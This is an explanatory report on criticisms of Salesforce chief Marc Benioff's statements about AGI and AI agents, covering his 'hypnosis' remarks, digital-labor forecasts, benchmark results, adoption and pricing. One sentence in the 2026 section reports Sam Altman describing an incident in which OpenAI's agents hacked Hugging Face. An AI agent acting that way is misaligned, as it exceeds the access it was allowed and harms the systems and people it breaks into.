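# Criticisms of Marc Benioff's claims about AI: dismissing AGI while promoting AI agents

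## What Benioff says about AGI and about AI agents

Marc Benioff is the co-founder, chair and chief executive of Salesforce, a San Francisco company that sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which businesses use to track their customers, sales and support requests. According to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026), the company took in $11.6 billion in the three months to the end of October 2026 and expects a little over $46 billion for the full year. Since October 2024 it has sold Agentforce, a product that companies use to build and run AI agents. In September 2026 Salesforce removed "Agentforce" from the names of top products, so that Sales Cloud, for instance, became Sales Cloud again, as Dina (2026) reported in *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names*. The agent platform is still called Agentforce.

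Benioff calls talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "hypnosis" while selling AI agents as a new kind of workforce. Journalists, financial analysts and rivals have asked whether both positions can be right. They have also asked whether customers are adopting and paying for the agents, and whether the jobs he has cut at Salesforce are consistent with his assurance that AI helps employees rather than replacing them.

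### What an agent does, and what AGI would be

AGI usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, though researchers do not agree on an exact definition or a test for it. An AI agent is something more modest, software that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps. A large language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce language and code.

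Suppose a customer writes to a shop because an order is going to the wrong address. The agent software passes the message to the language model, along with the customer's account record and the shop's rules about changes. The model identifies the request and picks a first step from the shop's list of allowed actions, such as looking up the order. Ordinary software carries out that step and returns the result. The model then picks each further step in turn, such as checking that the parcel has not left, changing the address and sending a confirmation. If the request falls outside the list, or the model cannot resolve it, a person takes over. In Windows Central's *AI agents reduce Salesforce workforce by 4,000*, Benioff compares this handoff to a self-driving Tesla returning control to the driver when it meets something it cannot handle.

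His favourite example is Salesforce's help site. In a December 2024 podcast interview, published by Fortune as *Agentic AI is a ‘new labor model, new productivity model’* (2024), he said that the company had moved the site completely to Agentforce. He said visitors get "pretty good" answers without logging in and better ones if they log in, because the agent can then see which products they own and what they have asked before.

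He also gave the example of hospital care. Benioff was wearing a boot, having ruptured an Achilles tendon while scuba diving, and he complained that patients have to remember everything themselves: drink the water after the scan, finish the drugs, come back for the repeat blood test. An agent could text to ask about the drugs and the pain, and then book the test for Tuesday at eight. The interviewer, Diane Brady, said that it sounded like "a high-end chatbot". Unlike a chatbot, which only answers, an agent can also act in the hospital's systems, in this case by booking the test. An agent could do all of this well and still be useless at almost anything else a hospital needs, which could not be true of an AGI.

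### The "hypnosis" charge

Benioff set out his view of AGI in August 2025 on Harry Stebbings's podcast, 20VC. He said he was "extremely suspect" (meaning suspicious) of anyone who uses the initials, and that everyone had been "sold hypnosis around what's about to happen with AI". The conversation turned to David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI lab, who had said that fewer than 1,000 people in the world count as elite AI talent. Benioff joked that Luan's job title was "a complete oxymoron", as Morgan and Semjonova report in *Why Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Isn’t Buying the AGI Buzz*, because no one can be head of something that does not exist.

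His reasons had to do with what language models are made of. He said today's models, which he finds "very cool", combine a finite set of algorithms that have improved a great deal with a "relatively finite" set of data from the internet. He said such a model is not a person, not intelligent and not conscious, and that it has no childhood and no compassion. "It's not a being," he said. Some of these claims are about what the system can do and others are about whether it has an inner life, but he did not distinguish between them.

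According to Morgan and Semjonova, Benioff said AGI could happen one day, "but it's not the state of technology today". His position is therefore narrower than the word "hypnosis" suggests. He was objecting to the forecast that AGI will arrive soon and to the people who make it, and he gave no date of his own.

In November 2024, Benioff said on a Wall Street Journal podcast that "we're hitting the upper limits of the LLMs right now" and that people had got drunk on "the ChatGPT Kool-Aid" (Martin, 2025, *5 Bold Predictions Marc Benioff Has About AI Agents*). He said that AI was a tool and that people had to keep it in perspective. His claim about upper limits went further than his later one on 20VC, because it concerned how much the models could still improve as well as what they could do at the time.

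Benioff used the word "hypnosis" before either podcast, in September 2024 at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, where he was launching Agentforce. He was criticizing the AI that Microsoft and other vendors were selling to businesses, not AGI. According to The Letter Two's *Marc Benioff Wants to Break the AI ‘Hypnosis’*, he meant that buyers had taken in the marketing without a clear idea of what the products could and could not do. He compared Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, to Clippy, the animated paper clip that used to interrupt people in Microsoft Office. He said vendors should "let the customer at it", so that buyers could test the products and see the actual numbers in front of as many other customers as possible.

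Benioff was partly competing with Microsoft. Liz Miller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told The Letter Two that he had announced a Salesforce Copilot on the same stage a year earlier, within a month of Microsoft's. He was also franker about his own product than the slogan suggested. He told reporters that some of the agents would work and some would "go horribly wrong", and called it a moment in his career when "we are rolling the dice a little bit".

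### The promise of digital labor

Benioff uses the term "digital labor" for AI agents that companies treat as workers rather than as software tools. In the December 2024 interview, he told Fortune that "software is about to become digital labor". He said the agents would replace human workers in some cases, and in others would augment them or do jobs that nobody had done before. He admitted more than once that he had little expertise in the area and did not yet have all the words for it.

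He also made the case in an essay on digital workers for Time, the magazine he owns. He brought up the essay when Brady asked him what he thought of being a media owner.

A month later, in January 2025, he presented the idea at the World Economic Forum in Davos, telling the audience that he and many of the other chief executives in the room would be the last to lead all-human workforces. From then on they would manage "not only human workers but also digital workers". Burleigh (2025), who covered the panel in *Marc Benioff says that from now on CEOs will no longer lead*, adds that he dismissed concerns about jobs and said the technology would support employees. Salesforce was then aiming for a billion agents among its customers within a year.

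Benioff gave his largest figure in March 2025, in a CNBC interview alongside the hedge fund manager Ray Dalio. He described the "digital labor revolution" as an opportunity worth 3 to 12 trillion dollars. The top of that range is four times the bottom, and the quotation includes neither a date nor a breakdown. As Martin quotes him, the opportunity includes a "robotic age" as well as agents, though critics and admirers tend to read the figure as a forecast for office software. Robots are agents with bodies in his account, and at the launch of Agentforce 2.0 he had given a driverless Waymo taxi as an example of digital labor because nobody was in the front seat. He was no more cautious about the product at that launch, saying that Agentforce would let any business build "a limitless workforce".

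By the time of the 20VC interview, he was also saying that AI did up to half the work at Salesforce and that he had cut about 4,000 support jobs.

### How the two positions can fit together

The best case for Benioff starts from the help site, where the agent gives a better answer to a customer who has logged in than to one who hasn't, because the model has more information. If that holds generally, an agent's value to a business depends heavily on things that have little to do with how close the model is to general intelligence: whether it has access to the customer's record and the company's procedures, and whether a person can take over when it gets stuck.

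Benioff told Fortune that Copilot could do no more for him than ChatGPT on his phone because nobody had connected it to the business. To get accurate results, he said, a company has to "ground" the model, which means supplying it with the relevant facts when it answers. This requires the company's data, its workflow, and its metadata, the labels that identify what the data are (for example, that a number is a phone number). He said Salesforce already holds all of these for its customers, including well over 200 petabytes of data, so Agentforce was "just a switch you're turning on". He put the accuracy of grounded agents at 95 to 98% in many cases but did not describe the test behind the figure.

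On this view, agents can do dull work that is still worth a lot of money. In 2025, Benioff told another podcast that Salesforce had failed to call back more than 100 million sales leads over 26 years because it had too few people, and that agents were now making the calls, according to Windows Central. Returning a phone call does not require a machine with the abilities of a good scientist. The gain comes from the volume of work and from doing jobs that previously went undone.

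Benioff's language is also more consistent than it first looks. Eight months before he said on 20VC that a language model is "not a being", he had told Brady that the hospital agent, which takes the role of the person who would otherwise phone the patient, is "not a somebody, it's software". In that sense, "worker" describes the job without implying anything about the mind of whatever does it. The distinction also showed on the Davos panel, where Benioff sat with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei guessed that by 2026 or 2027 there would be AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", which would be something very like AGI. Benioff's forecast that managers would have software agents on their staff could come true even if Amodei's did not.

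Salesforce has maintained this position in 2026. On an earnings call in August, Benioff disputed the theory that the most advanced models would make CRM software unnecessary. "Instead, they depend on it," he said, as quoted in *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’* (Millward, 2026). He cited a sixfold rise in agents' use of Salesforce's applications. In September the company released Koa, a model it built with Nvidia's technology solely to reason over customer records. Salesforce would have less reason to build such a specialized model if it thought it should wait for general intelligence. According to *AI progress and responsibility* (Albertson, 2026), the company's engineers trained Koa on synthetic data that drew on nearly 30 years of CRM work.

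### What he has said in 2026

Benioff had good opportunities to return to AGI at Dreamforce 2026, which opened on September 15, but he mostly asked questions. Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, joined him during the keynote, and he interviewed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later that day. *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that Benioff asked Amodei about his "biggest shock about where we are now", and Amodei named the pace of progress, in the economics as much as in the technology. Altman talked about a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and said that developers should pace their work so that safety stays ahead of capability.

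Benioff gave his own opinions to a reporter that afternoon, in an interview published on September 16. Herrera (2026), in *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*, describes him dismissing the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned over that fear, and much of Silicon Valley was discussing it. Benioff was more interested in liability. He compared the present to social media's early mistakes and said society has to hold companies responsible for their technology "before people are hurt". Product liability law could do this, as it does when a car malfunctions. He would not say whether governments should regulate AI companies. When ABC7 San Francisco asked him about Huang's view that no new laws were needed, he said it was "a very fluid moment" and that there were already regulations around the models.

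These views are about risk and responsibility and have little bearing on the AGI question. Someone who thinks AGI is far off would probably worry less about extinction, so the dismissal fits what he said in 2025, but he does not seem to have made the connection himself. His sales language had become more enthusiastic since the previous year, when he said that a language model was neither intelligent nor a being. In the keynote he introduced AIforce, software that connects a company's data and workflows to AI tools, and promised interfaces that would be "dynamic and intelligent" and "composable and alive", as Millward (2026) reports in *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026*.

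Then, on October 9, he wrote on X: "The era of Super Intelligence is here. AIForce is officially SIForce." Superintelligence usually means systems far more capable than humans across many tasks, a higher standard than AGI. Read literally, the post reverses what he said fourteen months earlier.

The circumstances make a literal reading doubtful. On September 29 President Trump had signed an order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents and websites. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, describes the new label as part of a wider effort to change the public story about AI. *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (The News International, 2026) points out that the order does not bind private companies, so Salesforce did not have to follow it. But on October 8 Trump wrote that anyone who still said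 "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY", and Benioff's announcement came the next day. Elon Musk had already promised to rename SpaceXAI. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce renames AIForce to SIForce after Trump’s push*, notes that a new name does not show that a product qualifies as superintelligence. Benioff's two sentences mention no new ability that would.

Benioff is therefore using a new word without offering a new account of AGI. The coverage of these appearances contains no sign that he has withdrawn or repeated the "hypnosis" charge.

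## Is it inconsistent to dismiss AGI and promise digital labor?

Gizmodo's *Marc Benioff Can’t Get Enough of the AI Hype* accused Benioff of inconsistency in August 2025, after his 20VC interview. It argued that he calls other people's AI forecasts hype while making equally large forecasts that favor the product he sells. It ended with the sarcastic remark that "It's just everyone else who is overpromising."

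The premises are mostly right. Benioff did call AGI talk hypnosis, and Gizmodo thinks he was right to doubt it. Gizmodo illustrated the size of his own forecasts with his essay in Time, where he wrote that AI would "fundamentally redefine how humans work, live, and connect". The 3 to 12 trillion dollars he had mentioned on CNBC would have been a better example. Salesforce has advertised both views together. Its summary of The Logan Bartlett Show's *EP 127*, a podcast interview with Benioff, lists his thoughts on the "current reality" of AGI alongside the "multi-trillion-dollar potential" of agents.

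What the premises prove is less clear. They might show that Benioff contradicts himself, that he asks others for better evidence than he offers, or only that he believes claims that are good for Salesforce. One of these criticisms could be right even if the others are wrong.

### Can both positions be true?

Agents could do a great deal of paid work even if AGI is not close, provided the work does not need a single system that can do most of what people can do. Benioff makes this argument in reply, citing support requests and sales calls. He was also wary of existing AI. According to SaaStr, a software-business site whose founder co-hosted the 20VC interview, he called reports of doctors growing "intellectually lazy" by relying on inaccurate AI "a huge warning sign".

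This reply is weaker when applied to Benioff's larger forecasts. Phoning a sales lead is a narrow job, but a "limitless workforce" worth trillions would have to do a great many kinds of job, which starts to resemble the usual meaning of AGI. Benioff could answer that the workforce would consist of thousands of different narrow agents. That is coherent, but somebody would have to build, connect and test an agent for each job, which would make the revolution slower and more expensive than the one he describes in his speeches.

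By one definition, Benioff was forecasting AGI himself. Gizmodo reports that, under an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, a system counts as AGI if it can earn profits of $100 billion or more, which is about 3% of the low end of Benioff's range for the digital labor market. A company with a modest share of that market could reach the threshold by selling call-center software. This is mainly a reason to distrust the definition, but it also shows that the supposed contradiction depends heavily on what people mean by AGI.

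The charge that Benioff applies a double standard is harder to answer. He judged AGI by "the state of technology today" but digital labor by what it might be worth in the future. In 2024 he had also told rival vendors to show customers the actual numbers, yet his own best-known number is difficult to check.

### Does AI do 30 to 50% of the work at Salesforce?

The 30% to 50% figure comes from a Bloomberg interview in June 2025. Benioff told Emily Chang that his head of engineering was seeing "productivity levels of 30% to 50%" in key functions such as engineering, coding, support and service. Chang asked whether he meant that AI was doing 30% to 50% of the work. He replied, "AI is doing 30% to 50% of the work at Salesforce now." His reply turned a claim about productivity in some departments into a claim about all the work in the company.

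Bob Evans, the founder of the industry site Cloud Wars, called Benioff one of the world's top visionaries on AI agents but gave him a C- for math in *Marc Benioff AI Report Card Includes A+ for Vision* (Evans, 2025). Salesforce had 76,000 employees in April 2025, and Evans asked how they were filling their days if AI was doing up to half of their work. He concluded that, without an explanation, Salesforce seemed to employ 30 to 50% more people than it needed.

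The answer depends on what "work" means. Suppose first that it means jobs, and that AI now does 30 to 50% of what 76,000 people used to do. That equals 22,800 to 38,000 full-time jobs. Salesforce would need only 38,000 to 53,200 people for the old workload, so its workforce would be 43 to 100% larger than necessary, an even bigger surplus than Evans calculated. Salesforce has not cut jobs on that scale. The roughly 4,000 support jobs that Benioff later said he had cut are about 5% of 76,000.

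If the saving is measured in hours, every job can stay in place. An employee with a 40-hour week would hand 12 to 20 hours of work to AI and spend that time on something else. Benioff told Chang that people could "move on to do higher-value work". Evans had heard that phrase hundreds of times from technology executives and wanted people to stop using it, because almost none of the executives ever described the work.

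Benioff's original wording, about productivity, implies an even smaller figure. If productivity means output per hour, a 30% rise lets a team do the same work in 77% of the time (1 divided by 1.3), and a 50% rise lets it do so in 67%. That saves 23 to 33% of hours, and only in the departments he named.

AI's share of the work can look much larger when measured in tasks than in hours. Suppose a hypothetical support desk gets 100 requests. The agent settles 50 easy ones that would each have taken a person five minutes, and people handle 50 hard ones at 25 minutes each. AI has done half the tasks but saved only a sixth of the time people would have needed to handle all 100.

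The claim can also be read to mean that agents do new work, such as calling old sales leads, and that employees have no less to do. If agents add 43 hours of new work for every 100 hours that people already do, AI does 30% of the enlarged total. This is probably the best answer to Evans, though it can hardly account for the whole range, because to reach 50%, agents would have to add as much work as all the employees already do.

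Salesforce has since published one figure in hours, for Slackbot, the assistant in its Slack messaging software. When it announced a partnership with Anthropic in August 2026, Salesforce (2026) reported that Slackbot saves its own employees 8.1 million hours a year. That is about 107 hours for each of its 76,000 employees, or roughly 5% of a 2,000-hour working year. The figure leaves out other tools, such as coding assistants and support agents, but they would have to save five to nine times as much as Slackbot to bring the total to 30 to 50% of hours. Benioff's claim may be true of tasks in some departments, but as a claim about the whole company's work it needs a definition, which he did not give.

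### How reliable are the agents?

A month before the Bloomberg interview, Salesforce's own researchers had published less flattering numbers in *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025). They built two imaginary companies inside real Salesforce software, one selling to businesses and the other to consumers, and filled them with about 84,000 synthetic records. For each company, they wrote 100 queries for each of 19 tasks, such as sending a support case to the right queue or spotting an invalid product combination in a quote. Nine language models tried to answer the queries by searching the records. The models got the whole request at once in half of the experiment, and in the other half they had to question a simulated customer, played by another language model, who gave out the details gradually.

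Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, succeeding on 58% of single-message requests at the consumer company and 54% at the business one, but on only 30% and 35% when it had to ask questions. It was much better at following set workflows, with 83 to 90% success on single messages. Given ordinary instructions, no model refused more than 3% of requests for confidential information, such as another customer's phone number. Explicit instructions to refuse raised Gemini's refusal rate to 24% on single messages but lowered its score on two customer-facing tasks from 39% to 33%.

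Salesforce answered that these were not its agents. Its *Why Generic LLM Agents Fall Short in Enterprise Environments* attributes the poor results to "generic LLM agents", which lacked the business context, reasoning engine and safeguards of Agentforce. This fits Benioff's argument that the system around a model matters more than the model. The obvious way to prove it was to give a CRMArena-Pro score for Agentforce, but Salesforce gave none. It also misdescribed one result, writing that agents failed to collect the necessary information in nearly half of the test cases (9 out of 20), when Huang and colleagues had drawn those 20 conversations only from Gemini's failures.

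A later result on the same benchmark supports Benioff. *CRMWeaver* (2025) starts with a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which averaged about 20% on its own. Training on this kind of business task and a memory of earlier tasks raised its average to 56% at the company that sells to businesses and 57% at the one that sells to consumers, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on single-message tasks. Most of the gain came from the training. A model far from general intelligence could therefore match a much larger one at this work.

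By October 2026 Salesforce had a stricter test, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), which gave sixteen systems 555 tasks that require changing records as well as finding them. An agent passes a task only if its actions, their order, what it told the customer and the resulting database all pass the task's checks. In one example, an agent gave the right reply and took the right steps but charged a $15.50 checkout twice, and the error showed only in the doubled loyalty points in the database. For the four systems the researchers examined this way, grading the reply alone would have overstated success by about 11 percentage points.

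Success ranged from 64% to 84%. The tasks differ from those in CRMArena-Pro, so the higher scores do not measure progress. Customer support, the job Benioff most often uses to advertise agents, was the hardest of the nine business areas, with an average of 56% and a best score of 68%. Scores were also lower when tasks had to be completed in every run. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the overall leader, averaged 86% across three runs but completed only 78% of the tasks in all three. It was also one of the cheaper models, costing about $16 for the whole test, against $191 for Claude Opus 5 in second place. This again fits Benioff's view that a business does not need the most powerful model available.

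An outside test produced less favorable results. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, tested agents on tasks in business software across eight areas, including customer service and human resources. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, completed 51% of the tasks.

Benioff's claim of 95 to 98% accuracy for agents with access to company data is well above all of these scores, but he may have been measuring single answers rather than finished jobs. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will finish a ten-step job without an error only about 60% of the time.

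### The turn to fixed rules

In December 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on language models. Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive, said the company had "more trust in the LLM a year ago". According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, she blamed the models' randomness and tendency to ignore instructions. Agents also tended to "drift" from their task when a customer asked about something else.

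The remedy was more deterministic software, which always does the same thing in the same circumstances. In the earlier example of a customer with a misdirected parcel, the language model would still work out what the customer wanted, but a fixed rule would make the software check whether the parcel had left before changing the address, whatever the model proposed. Salesforce's tool for combining the two is Agent Script.

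Salesforce denied that it had lost confidence in language models. Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of its AI business, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that "the LLM alone is not sufficient" and that the company had said so from the start. Computer Weekly's *Salesforce execs at TDX 25* gives this some support, describing executives at a 2025 developer conference who played down language models in favor of a "trinity" of data, applications and agents. *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy* also defends the company and ridicules the idea that it had abandoned language models for flowcharts. But Thattai conceded that the models' ability to reason consistently "can start to waver" as processes get more complicated, and that 90% consistency was not acceptable in finance or healthcare.

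Fixed rules are sensible engineering and fit Benioff's doubts about language models, but they fit his promise of "digital labor" less well. An employer expects a new worker to manage without a script for every important step, and an agent that needs one is closer to the ordinary software that Benioff said agents would replace. His own language has since moved toward acknowledging the need for fixed rules. "Probabilistic intelligence alone doesn't run a company, and deterministic systems don't reason," he said in Salesforce's August 2026 announcement.

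### What the newer models change

General-purpose models have improved greatly since Benioff's 20VC interview. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al.) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

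That counts against Benioff's November 2024 statement that language models were "hitting the upper limits". His later claim that they are "not intelligent" also looks weaker now. Before the release, Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI at work, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning its abilities are very uneven.

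The unevenness shows in tests by Epoch AI, a research group that tries models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The first round, in October 2026, used six models and 11 tasks. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave the verdict as "not yet", and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65% on the grading scheme. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models in that round met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

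Benioff can still say that AGI has not arrived, since an AGI should meet Epoch's standard on at least some tasks. But on 20VC he also mocked forecasts about "what's about to happen with AI", and a sixteenfold rise in 13 months fits those forecasts much better than it fits his claim of hypnosis.

The same results make digital labor more believable than it was when Benioff began selling it. He was already describing agents as a workforce in early 2025, but months later the best agent could complete only one freelance project in forty. The best agent can now complete about two in five. This gain came from better general models, not from customer records or Salesforce workflows. His forecast has therefore become more plausible largely because AGI enthusiasts were more right about the technology than he was.

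### Rivals, partners and self-interest

Gizmodo's charge of inconsistency over AGI came from a journalist, and it is unclear whether Microsoft or another rival has directly accused Benioff of the same thing. His quarrel with Microsoft is mostly about products, and he has done much of the attacking. In Masters of Scale's *Marc Benioff*, he criticizes Copilot and says there is a "fantasyland" in the way people talk about AI. The dispute also covers the future of business software. On the Logan Bartlett podcast he answered predictions by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and on 20VC he called the idea that applications like his would shrink to simple databases "crazy talk".

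Some of the companies whose forecasts Benioff doubted are now his partners. Salesforce owns a stake in Anthropic and joined a 2023 funding round through its venture arm. In August 2026 the two companies announced Claudeforce, a partnership whose first product lets salespeople work with their Salesforce records from inside Claude, with 37 ready-made skills for tasks such as preparing for meetings and reviewing deals. Claude is also the default model in Slack and in some Agentforce products, and each company is the other's customer. Salesforce benefits because Claude's actions still go through its software, which enforces the customer's business rules.

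On December 2, Salesforce launched ChatGPTforce, which does much the same for OpenAI's ChatGPT and connects to Dots, OpenAI's personal agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, notes that it follows similar links to Claude and Copilot.

These deals put into practice his argument that agents need business data and rules, but they weaken his old contrast between sensible agents and hypnotic AGI research, because the same models now serve both. They also complicate the accusation of self-interest. Benioff gains when customers believe in agents, and in 2025 he had a reason to play down AGI, since a sufficiently general system might make CRM software unnecessary. But Salesforce also gains if Anthropic succeeds, so his financial interests explain his enthusiasm for agents better than they explain his doubts about AGI.

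## Are customers adopting Agentforce and paying for it?

Customers are buying Agentforce, and their spending on it has risen quickly. Critics doubt that many customers use it for serious work, or that it earns enough to justify Benioff's talk of trillions. Salesforce publishes figures relevant to both doubts, but has changed what it counts several times.

### The sales record

At first Salesforce mostly counted deals. A paid deal is an Agentforce contract that brings in money, unlike a free or trial one, and one customer can sign several. Later the company put more weight on annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions and usage contracts in force on a given date. ARR can rise before revenue does. If a customer signs a $120,000-a-year contract on the last day of a quarter, ARR rises by $120,000 that day, but the quarter's revenue hardly changes.

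The deal counts up to mid-2025 come from Salesforce's results announcements. For autumn 2025, Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge* (2025) gives the number of paid deals, and Briefly's *Live* gives the total and the ARR. Briefly attributes all 18,500 deals to one quarter, but they are the total since launch. The January 2026 ARR comes from Eberly's *Agentforce Reaches $800 Million as Salesforce Posts Strong Q4*, and the April figure comes from Faisal's *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (2026). Salesforce (2026) published the July figure in its August results.

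| Quarter ending | Deals since launch | Paid deals | Agentforce ARR | Agentforce and Data 360 ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 5,000 | 3,000 | – | – |
| July 2025 | 12,500 | 6,000 | – | – |
| October 2025 | 18,500 | 9,500 | $540 million | nearly $1.4 billion |
| January 2026 | 29,000 | – | $800 million | $2.9 billion |
| April 2026 | – | – | about $1.2 billion | nearly $3.4 billion |
| July 2026 | – | – | over $1.5 billion | nearly $3.9 billion |
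| October 2026 | – | – | not published | – |

The last column, the figure Salesforce prefers to lead with, is the least useful for judging agents because it also counts Data 360, a product for bringing a company's data together. The combined figure doubled in the three months to January 2026, but Agentforce supplied only $260 million of the $1.5 billion increase. Much of the rest came from Informatica, a data-management company that Salesforce had just bought.

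The Agentforce column also has a problem, in that it probably includes older AI products that Salesforce moved under the new name. Salesforce described the $540 million of October 2025 as a 330% rise in a year, which implies about $126 million in October 2024. Agentforce only went on general sale that month, and it can hardly have won that much yearly business within weeks. In August 2026 the company widened the definition to include "our AI offerings, Slackbot and Headless 360". Headless 360 lets outside software use Salesforce without going through its screens. Some of the rise from $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion may therefore be relabeling.

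### How many customers use it?

Benioff says Salesforce has about 150,000 core customers. If each of the 9,500 paid deals came from a different customer, 6.3% of core customers were paying for Agentforce in October 2025. The true share was lower, because some customers had signed more than one deal. The same calculation gives 2% for January, so the share had tripled by October.

Published estimates of Agentforce adoption range from under 5% to 34%, probably mostly because they count different things. In July 2025, the 6,000 paid deals equaled 4% of Salesforce's core customers, and all 12,500 deals, including trials, equaled 8%. The 29,000 deals in January 2026 equaled 19%. The 34% estimate is well above all of these figures, so it probably covers a narrower group of customers or uses a looser definition of adoption. For example, a survey might reach mainly large companies, which have more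 money to try agents, or it might count any company with a pilot project.

Signing a contract is also different from putting an agent to work. Rebecca Wettemann, an analyst at the research firm Valoir, told SiliconANGLE (2026) in February that investors wanted to see more than new customers and contract sizes. She said Salesforce had to show a return on the investment and customers moving agents "into production at scale". In August, Millward reports, Salesforce said that 2,000 paying customers had gone into production during the quarter, 70% more than in the previous quarter. That is a real acceleration, but 2,000 is only 1.3% of core customers, and a customer "in production" might have just one agent answering simple questions.

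These figures suggest Salesforce fell far short of the January 2025 target of a billion agents within a year. Its results count contracts and tasks rather than agents, so the target can't be checked directly. But each of the 18,500 deals as of October 2025 would have needed to produce about 54,000 agents to reach it. Salesforce also reported that its agents and AI features had completed 7 billion tasks in total by the end of July 2026, which would be an average of only seven tasks each for a billion agents.

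### How much money does it bring in?

Almost all of Salesforce's business is still the software it sold before Agentforce. Agentforce's annual recurring revenue (ARR) of $1.5 billion equals 3.2% of the roughly $46.3 billion in revenue that Salesforce expects for fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027. A year earlier, ARR of $540 million equaled 1.3% of the company's $41.5 billion in revenue, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce Q4 strong, Agentforce picks up momentum*. The two measures are not strictly comparable, since ARR is a snapshot and revenue is a year's sales, but the ratio gives a fair idea of scale.

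Agentforce looks more important as a share of growth. Salesforce reported a 240% rise in Agentforce ARR for July 2026, which means Agentforce added roughly $1.06 billion of ARR in a year. Total revenue should grow by about $4.8 billion this fiscal year, including about $1.5 billion from Informatica and two smaller acquisitions. Agentforce would then account for about a third of the remaining $3.3 billion. This estimate is generous because it doesn't subtract any revenue that Salesforce moved into the Agentforce count, or any spending that customers shifted from ordinary licenses to agents.

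The contracts were small on average, at least in 2025. Dividing $540 million in annual recurring revenue by 9,500 paid deals gives an average of about $57,000 a year, and the real average was lower if that revenue included older AI products. That is a sensible budget for a large company's first project, but far less than it would spend on a new workforce.

### What one support case costs

Part of the trouble has been the price, which Salesforce has changed more than once. In the earlier example of the misdirected parcel, the agent takes four actions: it looks up the order, checks that the parcel has not left, changes the address and sends a confirmation.

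When Agentforce went on sale, Salesforce's list price was $2 a conversation. A buyer could predict the bill from the number of customers who wrote in, but a simple question, such as whether the shop opened on Sundays, cost as much as a difficult one like the parcel case.

In May 2025 Salesforce added a pricing scheme called Flex Credits. A customer buys 100,000 credits for $500, and a standard action uses 20 of them, or 10 cents' worth. The four actions in the parcel case now cost 40 cents. Credits are cheaper than the old price for any case with fewer than 20 actions, but the shop now has to guess how many actions an agent will take. An agent that searches several records before finding the order costs more than one that finds it immediately.

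Later that year, Salesforce introduced the Agentic Enterprise License Agreement, under which a company pays a fixed fee for use across its business. Salesforce negotiates the fee with each customer, so the parcel case has no standard price. If a shop pays $200,000 a year and has 100,000 cases, each costs $2, the same as under the launch scheme. At 500,000 cases, the cost falls to 40 cents each, the same as with credits, and above that the license is cheaper. The buyer gets a predictable bill but risks paying for agents that employees and customers ignore.

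In *Salesforce Q3 FY 2026* (2025), Futurum expected demand to improve as the new pricing and packaging took hold. Benioff presents the variety of pricing options as a strength. "Customers want to buy and want to price in different ways," he said in August 2026, adding that he had learned this "really aggressively recently". He listed charges per user, per agent, by consumption, by outcome and for overage (use beyond an agreed limit), and said this flexibility had helped Salesforce sign very large deals. He may be right about large customers, which have procurement departments to compare the offers, but a small business has to work out what an agent would cost under each of the five methods before finding out whether it works.

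### What analysts and partners found

In August 2025, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies found that customers were confused by Agentforce's pricing and could not see a clear return. The confusing pricing makes the return harder to see, because a company cannot easily show that an agent saves money without being able to predict its cost.

A year later TD Cowen, another investment bank, surveyed Salesforce's partners, the consulting firms that sell and install its software. A third saw strong interest in Agentforce, but none named it as the main driver of new bookings. Partners see what customers do after the sales presentation, but they may miss some Agentforce sales. A partner earns most from long installation projects, and if agents are as easy to turn on as Benioff says, some of the spending would never reach a partner. Still, a product that supplied about a third of Salesforce's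 growth might be expected to be the main driver for at least a few of them.

The same month, TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* described customers who were still working out how to benefit from agents and were unsure whether their data was ready. The doubt about data is awkward for Benioff, who said Agentforce was "just a switch you're turning on", because a company with duplicate accounts and incomplete records has to clean them up first.

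Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Salesforce Q4 FY 2026 Earnings Show Agentic AI Scaling, Guidance Steadies*, gives a milder version of the criticism. He saw adoption accelerating among large companies, but also customers fitting their AI spending to their budgets and waiting for proof of value. By his account, Agentforce is selling about as fast as expected for new business software, a respectable pace that still falls short of the revolution Salesforce promised.

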